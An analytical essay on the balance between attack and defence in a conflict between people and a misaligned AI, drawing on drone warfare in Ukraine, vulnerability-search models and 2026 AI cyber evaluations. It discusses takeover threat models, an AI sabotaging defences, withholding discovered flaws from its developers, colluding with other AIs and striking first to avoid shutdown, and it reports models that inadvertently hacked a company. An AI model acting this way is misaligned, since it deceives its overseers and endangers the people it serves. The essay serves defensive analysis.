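In the model, losses at each point follow a linear law, so an attacker whose units are twice as effective needs only half the local ratio. This twofold edge lowers B from 2 to 1, and when each side has five units, 2.5 now get through instead of none. The defenders have to hold all ten points at full strength to stop the attack. With a fourfold edge, B is 0.5 and even that defence fails. When each side has ten units, five get through, and the attacker gains from every equal increase in the two forces up to that size.

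The size of the edge matters most around the point where it cancels the defender's local advantage. Defenders can compensate for an inferior force by investing more until the edge reaches that point, but beyond it they can't close the front at any scale. In this example the threshold is a twofold edge, far below the hundredfold edge that an outnumbered force can need under the square law. But the attacker here matches the defender's numbers and chooses where to fight.

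Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together produce the shift towards defence. A fully defended point must hold, the defenders must be able to defend every point fully, and the attack must depend on at least one point failing. At lower investment, some point must also be weak enough to exploit. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile and the sides fire equal numbers, an average of 5 out of 10 missiles will hit, or 50 out of 100. Defenders can't easily pack interceptors densely enough to block every missile, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, though far from certain, that they could defend every point fully.

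An attacker can also prevent saturation by finding new points to attack. If the front in the example has 20 points instead of ten, and each side has a force of five, 2.5 units get through, the same gain as from a twofold edge. According to Cunningham, better searching by both sides eventually leaves no holes if defenders can permanently plug each one they find, but it favours the attacker if defenders can only watch the holes and have limited attention. An AI that was good at finding unfamiliar ways to attack could therefore do well without an advantage in any particular fight.

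### Drones along the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a rough test of the model, because both sides have multiplied their drones within a few years. Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French report cited in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). If cheap drones help both attackers and defenders, the model predicts that attack will gain at first and stall once drones cover the whole front.

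Russia's advance in Ukraine slowed in early 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that Russian forces gained an average of 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025. In the first four months of 2026 they gained 2.9 a day, down from 9.76 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure excludes areas that Russian soldiers had only infiltrated. Euromaidan Press (2026), a Ukrainian news site, attributes the change to Ukraine having enough $500 drones to stop any sustained advance along a 1,200-kilometre front. In October, Myre (2026), in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, described a front that had barely moved in four years.

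There is less evidence that drones favoured attackers at first, and any early advantage they gave was small. In 2025, Russian units used longer-range drones to cut Ukrainian supply routes, which helped them take the city of Pokrovsk, but the campaign lasted 22 months. Re: Russia, a site that analyses Russian affairs, estimates that Russia gained 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres in a year, less than 1% of Ukraine, and suffered roughly 100 casualties for each square kilometre.

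Soldiers on both sides still look for gaps. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, published by the American research institute CSIS, reports that Ukrainian positions could be up to 1,000 metres apart, usually with nothing behind them. Small Russian teams searched for the openings, and more infantry and drones then went through towards headquarters and drone operators. In the model, such a thin line should collapse. It didn't, partly because attackers couldn't mass in front of it. The Institute for the Study of War describes a zone 15 to 25 kilometres deep on either side of the front in which drones threaten anything that moves, and says that neither side could assemble large forces within 30 kilometres of the line. Russian attackers therefore often moved in groups of one to three.

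Suppose that, in the example, surveillance lowers the most an attacker can concentrate at one point from one unit to 0.2. Defenders then need only one unit, spread over ten points, to stop every attack, instead of five. By this reasoning, surveillance helps defenders more by preventing the attacker from concentrating than by adding strength at each point.

Defenders are also vulnerable when they can be seen. In *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, Maurin (2026) describes two positions that his platoon held near Pokrovsk in January 2025. In a large open trench, the first eight men were out of action within a day and the next four within ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six men in two hidden holes held out for ten days against the same assault. Two positions are limited evidence, but the contrast suggests that the outcome depended heavily on factors other than the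 number of soldiers.

The difficulty of massing forces is also temporary. In spring 2026, Ukrainian forces concentrated drones to gain local control of the air, struck Russian air defences and supplies, and then drove armoured vehicles up to 19 kilometres behind earlier Russian positions. The Institute expects such gains to last only until Russia adapts. It also attributes Russia's difficulties to other causes, including better Ukrainian planning, the loss of access to Starlink satellite internet, and casualties that exceeded recruitment, so the number of drones can't explain the whole change. For an AI, the evidence suggests that coordinating many machines in one place for a short time is valuable, and could matter more than the average quality of each machine.

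### Has the balance ever changed much?

Russia and Ukraine each copied the other's methods within months. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that this is normal, and that even technological revolutions have rarely upset the balance between attack and defence for long. His main evidence is the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. It varies enormously from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies moved from swords to air strikes. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, but hackers still haven't overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a genome fell by a factor of about a million without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

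He suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker also has to defend. Invaders must hold what they conquer, and hackers must protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also makes its users easier to attack.

Tabarrok (2024), in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that in frightening forecasts the attacker usually improves while the defender does not. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies would buy any countermeasure that cost less than the ships it saved. The forecast loss is therefore an upper limit, and the more a new weapon threatens, the more defenders can afford to spend against it. A commenter replied that this assumes an affordable countermeasure exists. Another argued that opponents stay in balance when the advantage shifts slowly enough for them to adapt, but that a fast,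 large shift can let one eliminate the other.

O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the balance matters for judging the danger from misaligned AI, but doubts that war deaths can measure it. The balance is specific to two opponents and an objective, while the death rate covers the whole world. Strong defences can also raise the death rate by prolonging a war, as in the First World War. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four largest political groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%. This supports the view that strong groups can absorb weaker ones, though states also grow by settlement, purchase and agreement.

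Low losses can also hide a change in the balance because people expose only what they can protect. Modern encryption gave defenders a large advantage and made online commerce possible. Without it, people would keep far less money online, and thieves might still steal about the same share.

O'Keefe's reply about time is more damaging to Tabarrok's conclusion. A conquered society gains nothing if its conqueror loses the advantage a century later. Suppose an attacker with a new method needs 60 days to win, and defenders need 90 days to field a countermeasure. The defenders would be defeated 30 days before their countermeasure was ready. Tabarrok's evidence shows that people have usually adapted eventually, but to estimate the edge an AI needs, we would have to know whether they could adapt before the AI won.

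O'Keefe also questions whether an AI would face the restraint that Tabarrok relies on. Human attackers have to fear their own weapons because enemies copy them. An AI might use a weapon that harms only living things, so it would need no defence against it. It could also prevent copying by keeping its methods secret or relying on science that people don't understand. O'Keefe limits this argument to an AI that no longer needs human labour. Until industry is automated, an AI would depend on people to run power stations and replace hardware, so attacking them would harm the AI too.

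O'Keefe's last reply is that the worst wars have become deadlier. No known war before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of world population, but several wars a century have done so since. A reader offered a less alarming explanation, that early wars could be just as destructive for the countries involved but were local and happened at different times. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population and barely affected the world total, whereas the world wars drew in many countries at once. O'Keefe also notes that the deadliest past conflicts killed barely more than 1% of humanity, so the record gives no reason to think a war that kills everyone is likely.

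### Why cheap defence may not prevent an attack

Each pair of opponents has at least two balances between attack and defence, because either side could attack. Even a precise measure of one balance would leave out others that affect whether a war starts.

Suppose an AI has to spend $2 to overcome each $1 that people spend on their own protection. Suppose also that it has to spend $5 on protecting itself for each $1 that people spend on trying to shut it down, perhaps because it depends on a few data centres. If people have $1 billion to spend on either defence or attack, the AI needs $2 billion to defeat their defences or $5 billion to withstand their attack, so striking first is cheaper for it. People have the same incentive to strike first, because against an AI with $10 billion they need $5 billion to defend themselves and only $2 billion to attack.

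Multiplying the two balances gives a rough test, in which any result below one favours attack by both sides. Here the result is 2/1 × 1/5, or 0.4. Better human defences would change the incentive only if they raised the AI's cost of attack above $5 for each $1. People could also change the incentive by making the AI less afraid of being shut down, but this would make the AI harder to control, even though it would be easier to defend against.

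This calculation leaves out a great deal. It assumes that money is equally useful for attack and defence, and that both sides expect a fight. Garfinkel and Dafoe, like many earlier scholars, separate the advantage of moving first from the efficiency of spending, and a full analysis would need to include both. But the example shows that a ratio that favours human defenders doesn't guarantee that an AI would leave them alone.

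A defence against one attacker can also increase the threat from another. A border wall that protects a country from one neighbour may encourage another to attack, if that neighbour had held back for fear that the damage would spread across the border to its own people. Similarly, companies that use one AI system to protect themselves against another could become more exposed to the system protecting them.

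### Can success in one domain defeat every layer?

Many proposals for defence against AI rely on layers, such as tests before release, monitoring afterwards, secure computers and protected infrastructure. Each layer misses some attacks, but an attack has to get past every layer to succeed. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, fewer than 1% get through.

A common objection is that a misaligned AI needs to win in only one domain that is sufficient for takeover, such as hacking, manipulation or weapons, because the other defences could not then stop it. This is true by definition if "sufficient" means that no other defence could stop the AI, but it is uncertain whether such a domain exists.

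The AI's chance of success depends on how the layers are arranged. Suppose the three layers guard separate routes, and the AI needs to get through only one. An AI that tries all three succeeds about 49% of the time, even though each layer is as strong as before. The same is true in the invasion model, where one weak point lets the attacker in.

Lasting control may instead require success at several tasks. An AI might have to secure its power supply, defeat or win over armed forces, keep its hardware working and stop people from building a rival. Defenders would then need to stop it at only one of these. If the AI has an independent 70% chance at each of the four, its chance of succeeding at all of them is only 24%. I find this more plausible for an AI that still depends on human industry, since breaking into a network doesn't in itself provide electricity or spare parts.

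These chances are probably not independent, though. An AI clever enough to pass one test may pass the others for the same reason, and access gained through hacking could help it manipulate people or take over machines. Loyal AI systems would also have to respect laws and borders, while a misaligned AI could steal money and run on stolen computers. But the loyal systems would have other advantages, such as legal access to resources and the cooperation of the authorities. Monitoring can help in several domains at once, because an AI that defeats one layer may still leave traces that another detects.

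### Buterin, Kokotajlo and the race to build defences

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a misaligned AI gains the trust of governments, builds up its own industry, and kills almost everyone in a sudden strike in 2030. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while other people's defences stay roughly where they are. He points out that medicine in the same scenario can cure ageing by 2029. He also argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit the world's buildings with sensors and air filters.

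Some of the defences he proposes multiply one another's effects. He imagines cleaner air cutting the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, early detection threefold, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, which together would cut it 18-fold. He also expects software security to favour defenders in the end, and wants people to have personal AI systems that warn them of manipulation. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly weaker than the persuader.

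Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position, because it would have much to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win easily. Tullock's formula suggests how much larger an edge an AI might need if it wanted better odds. With equal numbers, it needs no edge for a 50% chance of winning, a ninefold edge for 90% and a 99-fold edge for 99%. Nobody has measured whether a conflict with AI would follow this formula. An AI that expected to be shut down soon would have less to lose and might accept far worse odds.

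He names three conditions without which his defences might exist but protect no one. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, disputes these conditions more than the technology. He agrees that a careful rival with a loyal superintelligence could block any particular method of attack. But he expects no such rival to exist, because the leading companies would merge with their competitors or drive them out. The same misaligned systems would then design the defences. Without openly refusing, they could run many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them, and people would struggle to tell sabotage from an honest disagreement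 about priorities.

Tom Davidson, one of several people who debated this with Kokotajlo, thought developers could check an AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts separately, and treating the AI's omission of a good idea as a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders already disagree with AI companies about which safety measures matter, and that this rarely produces enough agreement to force a change. Davidson's test seems more useful if developers are already suspicious, because they then need only a reason to investigate and don't have to convince everyone.

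Kokotajlo feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose during a period of very fast progress. Davidson considered a six-month gap manageable because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover could take years. Each could be right about a different kind of attack. A six-month lead in software might decide a contest between computer networks within days, while an AI that had to build factories first would give its rivals time to catch up.

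Kokotajlo's strongest point is that even if Buterin's defences kept a country's people alive and its power grid running through the first strike, the country would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's largest economies. Kokotajlo conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that slower progress would leave more room for defence. But if the leading AI already controls most of the world's industry, surviving its first attack only delays defeat. These defences are most useful while other groups still control enough factories, energy and computing power to keep fighting.

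Having several independent AI developers would help preserve that capacity only if some of their systems remained loyal. Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with people and expose the others, since people could offer it a legally protected share. Finnveden supported offering such deals, but doubted that people would credibly promise enough to satisfy an AI that wanted a large part of all future resources.

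## Cyber conflict, where forces do not wear each other down

Buterin's defences would protect people only if an AI couldn't disable them all at once by hacking. A force ratio is a poor guide to whether it could. An attacker who has written one working tool can run ten thousand copies of it at almost no cost, and one flaw in a popular program can give the attacker access to every computer that runs it. A single patch stops every copy on the computers where owners install it. Neither side grows weaker through fighting, because the attacker may lose nothing in a failed attack that it can't copy again, so there are no losses to calculate with Lanchester's equations.

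It isn't clear what to count in a ratio of attacking to defending forces. If one tool breaks into a million computers, counting tools against computers makes a winning attacker look outnumbered a million to one. Money is also hard to count, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. A more useful quantity is the number of flaws that the attacker knows about and the defenders don't.

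### A model of undiscovered flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that number with a second contest success function, alongside the one for their invasion model. A program contains N flaws. The attacker and the defenders search for them separately, with efforts A and D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. "Defenders" here means everyone who wants the flaws repaired. A flaw that only the attacker has found is a zero day, and the attacker's expected number of zero days is:

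E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor, min(N, A), is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defenders have missed. Multiplying the two assumes that the searches are unrelated, so the defenders are no more likely to know about a flaw the attacker finds than about any other. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left to find.

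Suppose there are ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one. If each side spends two units, the attacker finds two flaws and the defenders miss 80% of them, so the attacker expects 1.6 zero days. With five units each it expects 2.5, with eight units 1.6, and with ten units none. As both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at first and the defenders benefit later, as on the front with ten points of attack.

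Large programs may be near the low end of this range. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that defenders' searches for flaws do little to stop attacks because attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws. If a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, they will have one in common on average, leaving the attacker with 99. The model gives the same result at that level of effort but predicts that a thorough enough search would reverse it.

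### What a capability edge buys

An attacker that searches twice as well finds as many flaws as one with twice as many copies, so the model can represent a capability edge as extra effort. The table gives the expected number of zero-days among ten flaws.

| Defenders' effort | Attacker with equal effort | Twice the effort | Ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
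| 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the attacker's effort doubles its zero days when the defenders have found two or five of the ten flaws. When they have found eight, doubling adds only 0.4 zero days, because the attacker runs out of flaws to find. The attacker gains nothing from an edge larger than N/D, the total number of flaws divided by the number the defenders have found. That limit is fivefold when the defenders have found two flaws, twofold when they have found five, and 1.25-fold when they have found eight.

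But an attacker that needs only one zero day can be much weaker than the defenders. If the defenders use D units of effort, the attacker needs 10/(10 − D) units to find one zero day on average. That is 2 units when the defenders use 5, and 5 units when they use 8. Once the defenders have found nine flaws, the attacker has to find all ten.

These figures change if both sides use similar AI systems, which may tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that more overlap favours the defenders. In the extreme case, both sides find flaws in the same order, and the attacker keeps only those it finds after passing the defenders' total. The attacker then needs an edge in effort to have any zero days. Equal effort gives it none at any level, and twice the effort gives it 2, 5, 2 and 0 in the four rows of the table.

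Defenders can't observe N, the total number of flaws, directly, but two separate searches give a rough estimate. If each search finds ten flaws and four of them turn up in both, each has probably found about 40% of the total. That suggests 25 flaws in total, of which nine are still unknown. If the two search tools have similar blind spots, the true number is higher.

The model also assumes that enough effort will find any flaw. Suppose two of the ten flaws are too subtle for the defenders to find, however much they spend. An attacker able to find those two will always have them available, and the defenders couldn't find them by running more copies of a weaker AI. In that case, an edge in ability is worth more than an equal edge in numbers.

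An AI that already works for the defenders might need no capability edge. If their software has ten flaws and the AI finds them all but reports only eight, it keeps two zero days, and the defenders may believe their search was complete. Lohn similarly points out that human insiders can do great damage with modest technical skill because they already have access.

### Unrepaired flaws, new code and deceived people

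In the model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defenders find it. In practice somebody has to write a repair and every owner has to install it. If defenders repair only a share *r* of the flaws they find before an attack, the formula becomes:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − r × min(N, D)) / N

Suppose both sides find all ten flaws and *r* is 80%. The attacker now has two usable flaws instead of none. More searching by the defenders can't reduce that number, but raising the repair rate to 90% would halve it.

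New code matters for a similar reason. If programmers add five flaws a month and each stays open for two months on average, about ten are open at any time. If AI helps programmers write twice as much code at the same error rate, that number rises to about 20 unless defenders also halve the time they take to find and repair each flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage in the long run if search tools found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

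They leave attacks that deceive people, such as phishing, to future work. The idea of saturation fits these attacks poorly. A software repair protects every copy of a program, but warning one employee doesn't protect the others, and the employee who was warned may still make a mistake later. Using AI in place of people for some decisions could help, since security specialists often consider people the weakest link. But Lohn notes that AI models can also be manipulated, and have historically become easier to manipulate as they grew more capable.

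### Forty-four effects and no verdict

The vulnerability model covers one kind of cyberattack. Lohn looked at the whole field by collecting nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict from work by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. He then considered how AI might change each of them and arrived at 44 expected effects. Some of these favour attack and others defence, and he concludes that the field has too many aspects for a single answer.

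Several of the original arguments oppose each other. For example, one is that attackers need only one success, and another is that they must get through every defence. Both can be true, depending on how the defences are arranged, so we can learn little about who wins a particular conflict by counting the arguments on each side.

The same advance can help both attackers and defenders. If AI reached the level of human experts, a small hospital could have a skilled defender it can't afford today, while criminals could gain abilities that only states have now. Speed may matter less than it seems, because computers already do much of the work automatically and attackers often move slowly to avoid notice. AI can also do dull work that people tend to neglect, such as checking code and reading alerts.

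Lohn gives other reasons for withholding a verdict. The balance could refer to the cost of an attack, the damage it does, or the influence a country gains by threatening one. The answer also depends on whether a few companies control access to the best AI or anyone can download it. He calls his individual assessments preliminary. He reached them by structured brainstorming and did not measure the size of each effect, so they can't be added up to estimate an edge.

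Lohn is more certain about what no level of intelligence could do. An attacker can't copy data faster than the connection allows. At 100 million bits per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to copy. Mathematicians can also prove that some software contains no flaws of a given kind, so an attacker can target only the assumptions behind the proof, such as reliable hardware. Lohn thinks a very intelligent AI would be more likely to find a way around such assumptions than to break the limits.

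### AI in attack and repair during 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can carry an attack on their own, using two simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes one as a corporate network that takes 32 steps to defeat and the other as an industrial control system that takes seven. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten. No model had completed both before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts.

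AISI says its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off alerts. The results therefore overstate what the same models would achieve against a company that was watching for attacks. Newer systems can also do more than these results show. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later model Astra reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI planned to give only trusted testers access to its strongest cyber abilities at first.

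AISI's measurements also give a rough way to convert a lead in time into a capability edge. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, an AI six months ahead could handle tasks 2.4 times as long. At the institute's previous estimate of eight months per doubling, it could handle tasks 1.7 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outpaced both rates, so a six-month lead could now give a larger edge.

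If an edge of 2.4 in task length meant finding 2.4 times as many flaws, which it needn't, the vulnerability model suggests that the edge would be more than an attacker could use against defenders who had already found half the flaws. Against defenders who had found a fifth, it would be less than half the largest edge the attacker could use. The six-month gap that Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about could therefore be decisive or nearly useless, depending on how much the defenders had searched beforehand.

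More computing power can make up for some of the difference in ability. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each tenfold increase in the computing power used during an attempt added about the same amount of progress on the simulated attacks, with no sign of levelling off. Computing power is therefore an inefficient substitute for ability, since making two such gains takes a hundred times as much of it.

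Defenders are using the same abilities. In a two-week trial, engineers and security staff at AISI used several leading models to look for configuration errors in a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems. The trial was small, and correcting one organisation's settings doesn't protect anyone else. But unlike tests of finding flaws, it included fixing them, which determines how many usable flaws remain when both sides search well.

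Defenders may also be slow to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some signatories sell AI or security products, but they also see what new models can do before outsiders do. In the model's terms, they were urging defenders to raise D while friendly parties still held most of the best search tools.

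### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Most encryption in use has no proof of security. Experts trust it because nobody has broken it, and Lohn warned in 2025 that a sufficiently intelligent AI might break it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was just moving to new algorithms and AI could test them first.

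On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography already in use online. The weaknesses had been there from the start, but human cryptographers had apparently missed them, so they may be an example of flaws that more of the same kind of effort might not have found.

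The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

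As far as anyone has disclosed, defenders learned of these weaknesses first, but the statement doesn't rule out that someone else found them earlier and kept quiet. Most defenders still don't know which algorithms are weak. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises the government for not naming them and warns that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. Secrecy slows attackers too, so how much it harms defenders depends on whether they can replace the weak algorithms without knowing which ones they are. They can do so by moving everything to the new standards, but that is a large job.

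This takes much longer than an ordinary software repair. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a June presidential order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If a rival found the same weaknesses at the end of 2027, the two companies should already be safe, but some agencies could remain exposed for another seven years. The National Security Agency (NSA) has since told operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster. It also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, and no repair can protect data they have already copied.

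Britain is partly protected because it had begun preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. About 70% of its internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to the National Cyber Security Centre. But the new standards may also have weaknesses. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of those standards. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for present systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one form of lattice cryptography.

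The response could also slow the defenders' search. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for resuming it. He considers the halt unwise and doubts it would work. In the vulnerability model, a halt lowers D without lowering the effort of foreign attackers. The case for a halt is stronger if the attacker might be the AI doing the searching. An unreleased model that finds a weakness has the information before its developers do, and a misaligned one could withhold it from them or pass it on to others. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

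### From access to lasting control

An intruder who gets into the computer that runs a water pump may be able to stop the pump. Controlling the water supply is harder, because the intruder has to keep access after the staff notice, and the staff must be unable to run the pump by hand or replace the computer.

The number of systems an AI could control at once depends on how fast it compromises them and how long defenders take to recover them. If it compromised 200 systems a day and defenders recovered each one after five days, its total would level off at about 1,000, however long the conflict lasted. Doubling either the rate of compromise or the recovery time would double that total. If recovery took 50 days, the AI would control about 10,000 systems with no increase in skill. An AI that compromised many systems at once through a shared flaw could control far more for a few days, but it would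 lose them if defenders could restore them faster than it found new ways in.

Past cyberattacks have mostly had limited effects. Lohn reports the common view that the damage has been small and reversible, and thinks the modest role of cyber operations in Russia's invasion of Ukraine gives it some support. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear site, used four Windows zero-days and damaged equipment, but Iran kept control of the site. These were human operations with limited aims, and states may have held back for fear of retaliation, so they are weak evidence about an AI that was trying to take control and had no reason to stop.

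AISI's test on a simulated industrial control system shows that current models can attack software connected to machinery, at least when nobody resists. The test ends when the attack succeeds, so it doesn't measure whether a model could keep the machinery running for its own purposes. To do that, an AI would need electricity, spare parts and maintenance, and it would have to control robots or persuade people to do the physical work. People could also disconnect the systems it had taken.

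Some gains from a cyberattack, such as stolen secrets, would last even after defenders cut off the attacker's access and restored their computers. Lohn thinks people who consider cyber effects small may undervalue this steady collection of information. An AI could use a few hours of access to steal money, weapon designs or a copy of another AI, and then use them in a conflict where force ratios apply. The theft would change each side's resources and starting position in that conflict without deciding it.

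Recovery may also become harder as people automate more of the physical world. Lohn warns that workers lose skills they no longer practise, and that designers may leave manual controls out of industrial systems run by AI. A water company that now needs five days to restore its computers can run its pumps by hand in the meantime. If the pumps had no manual controls and the staff had never run them, customers would have no water for those five days.

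## Guerrilla war and other conflicts that the weaker side wins

Armies, like computer intruders, can find it harder to keep control than to get in. Mack (1975) points out in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* that France held Indochina for more than sixty years with about 15,000 locally based soldiers, then lost it in 1954 despite having nearly 200,000. The United States later sent 500,000 soldiers to Vietnam but withdrew.

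In asymmetric conflicts such as guerrilla wars, the sides differ greatly in strength and fight by different methods. The weaker side can win by hiding, or by inflicting more losses than the stronger side will accept. A misaligned AI might do either while it was still weak, and so might people who had lost their armies and governments.

### Hidden fighters and exposed troops

Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, combined Lanchester's two laws to describe an ambush. T regular troops stand in the open, where each of G guerrillas can aim at them and kills *g* of them per day. The troops can't see the guerrillas, so they fire into the area where the guerrillas are hiding. Each soldier kills a fraction *c* of the remaining guerrillas per day:

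dT/dt = −g·G

dG/dt = −c·G·T

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dT/dG = g/(cT), so cT·dT = g·dG. Integrating both sides gives:

cT²/2 − gG = constant

The troops win if this quantity is positive at the start, and the guerrillas win if it is negative. The sides are even when 2gG = cT².

The value of hiding depends on what else the troops' fire might hit. Suppose there are 1,000 guerrillas, and any fighter who can see an enemy kills one every 100 days. In the open, 1,000 troops would match them. Now put the guerrillas in a wood with 1,000 hiding places, all occupied at first. The troops' early shots hit as often as before, but as guerrillas die, more shots fall on empty places. Matching the guerrillas now takes about 1,400 troops. *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* (Kress, 2020) presents this version, in which hiding multiplies the number of troops needed by only √2.

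If the guerrillas instead make up 1% of a town of 100,000 people and look like everyone else, only one shot in 100 hits a guerrilla at first. This makes *c* a hundred times smaller, so the army needs about 14,100 soldiers. Hiding helps the guerrillas as much as 13,100 extra fighters would. An army of 20,000 would win but lose about 5,900 soldiers.

If one person in 100 is a guerrilla, an army that fired at random would hit 99 bystanders for each guerrilla, so the calculation makes more sense for patrols that stop people in the street to search for guerrillas. The break-even ratio of troops to guerrillas is √(2P/G), where P is the whole population and G is the number of guerrillas. It rises to about 45 when one person in 1,000 is a guerrilla.

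Terrain can also help a small force that isn't hiding. Kress describes defenders at the mouth of a narrow pass, where all of them can fire at the attackers but only the leading attacker can fire back. If each soldier who can fire kills at the same rate, ten defenders can hold off 50 attackers, and 100 can hold off 5,000.

### Intelligence about the enemy

Troops usually have some information from informants, cameras or captured documents. Kress and MacKay added this to Deitchman's model by letting a share μ of the troops' fire be accurately aimed while the rest falls at random. Applied to the 1,000 guerrillas in the town, their formula gives these break-even numbers:

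| Share of fire guided by intelligence | Troops needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14,100 |
| 1% | 7,800 |
| 10% | 3,100 |
| 50% | 1,400 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Using information to guide a tenth of an army's fire helps it as much as raising every soldier's kill rate 21-fold. As Kress says, a small percentage increase in the kill rate is worth more than the same percentage increase in information. But an army that starts with almost no information can multiply it many times over, and it can rarely improve its weapons that much.

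Poor information also creates new enemies. In another model Kress describes, fire that misses the guerrillas hits civilians, and some of the survivors join the insurgency. Suppose 10% of the fire is well aimed and guerrillas are a tiny part of the population. The troops then hit about nine civilians for each guerrilla. If those nine casualties produce more than one recruit, the insurgency grows. Doubling the troops doubles both the guerrillas killed and the recruits gained, so it doesn't help. Kress adds that information tends to get worse as guerrillas become scarcer, in which case the government may be able to contain an insurgency but never eliminate it.

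Popular support has an even larger role in the model in *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011). Each side draws its resources from the people it controls and fights better among its own supporters. The outcome depends on how the population divides and on how quickly each side frees friendly regions compared with how quickly its enemy captures them, regardless of either force's initial size. If 40% of people support the rebels, the government wins outright only if the rebels free their own regions less than 1.5 times as fast as the government captures them. If the rebels do better than that, they survive, but they can't win without also becoming effective in regions that oppose them.

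This result assumes that loyalties are fixed. When Atkinson and colleagues let people drift towards whichever side controls more of the country, no stalemate is stable. One side ends up with everything, so an early lead can decide the war.

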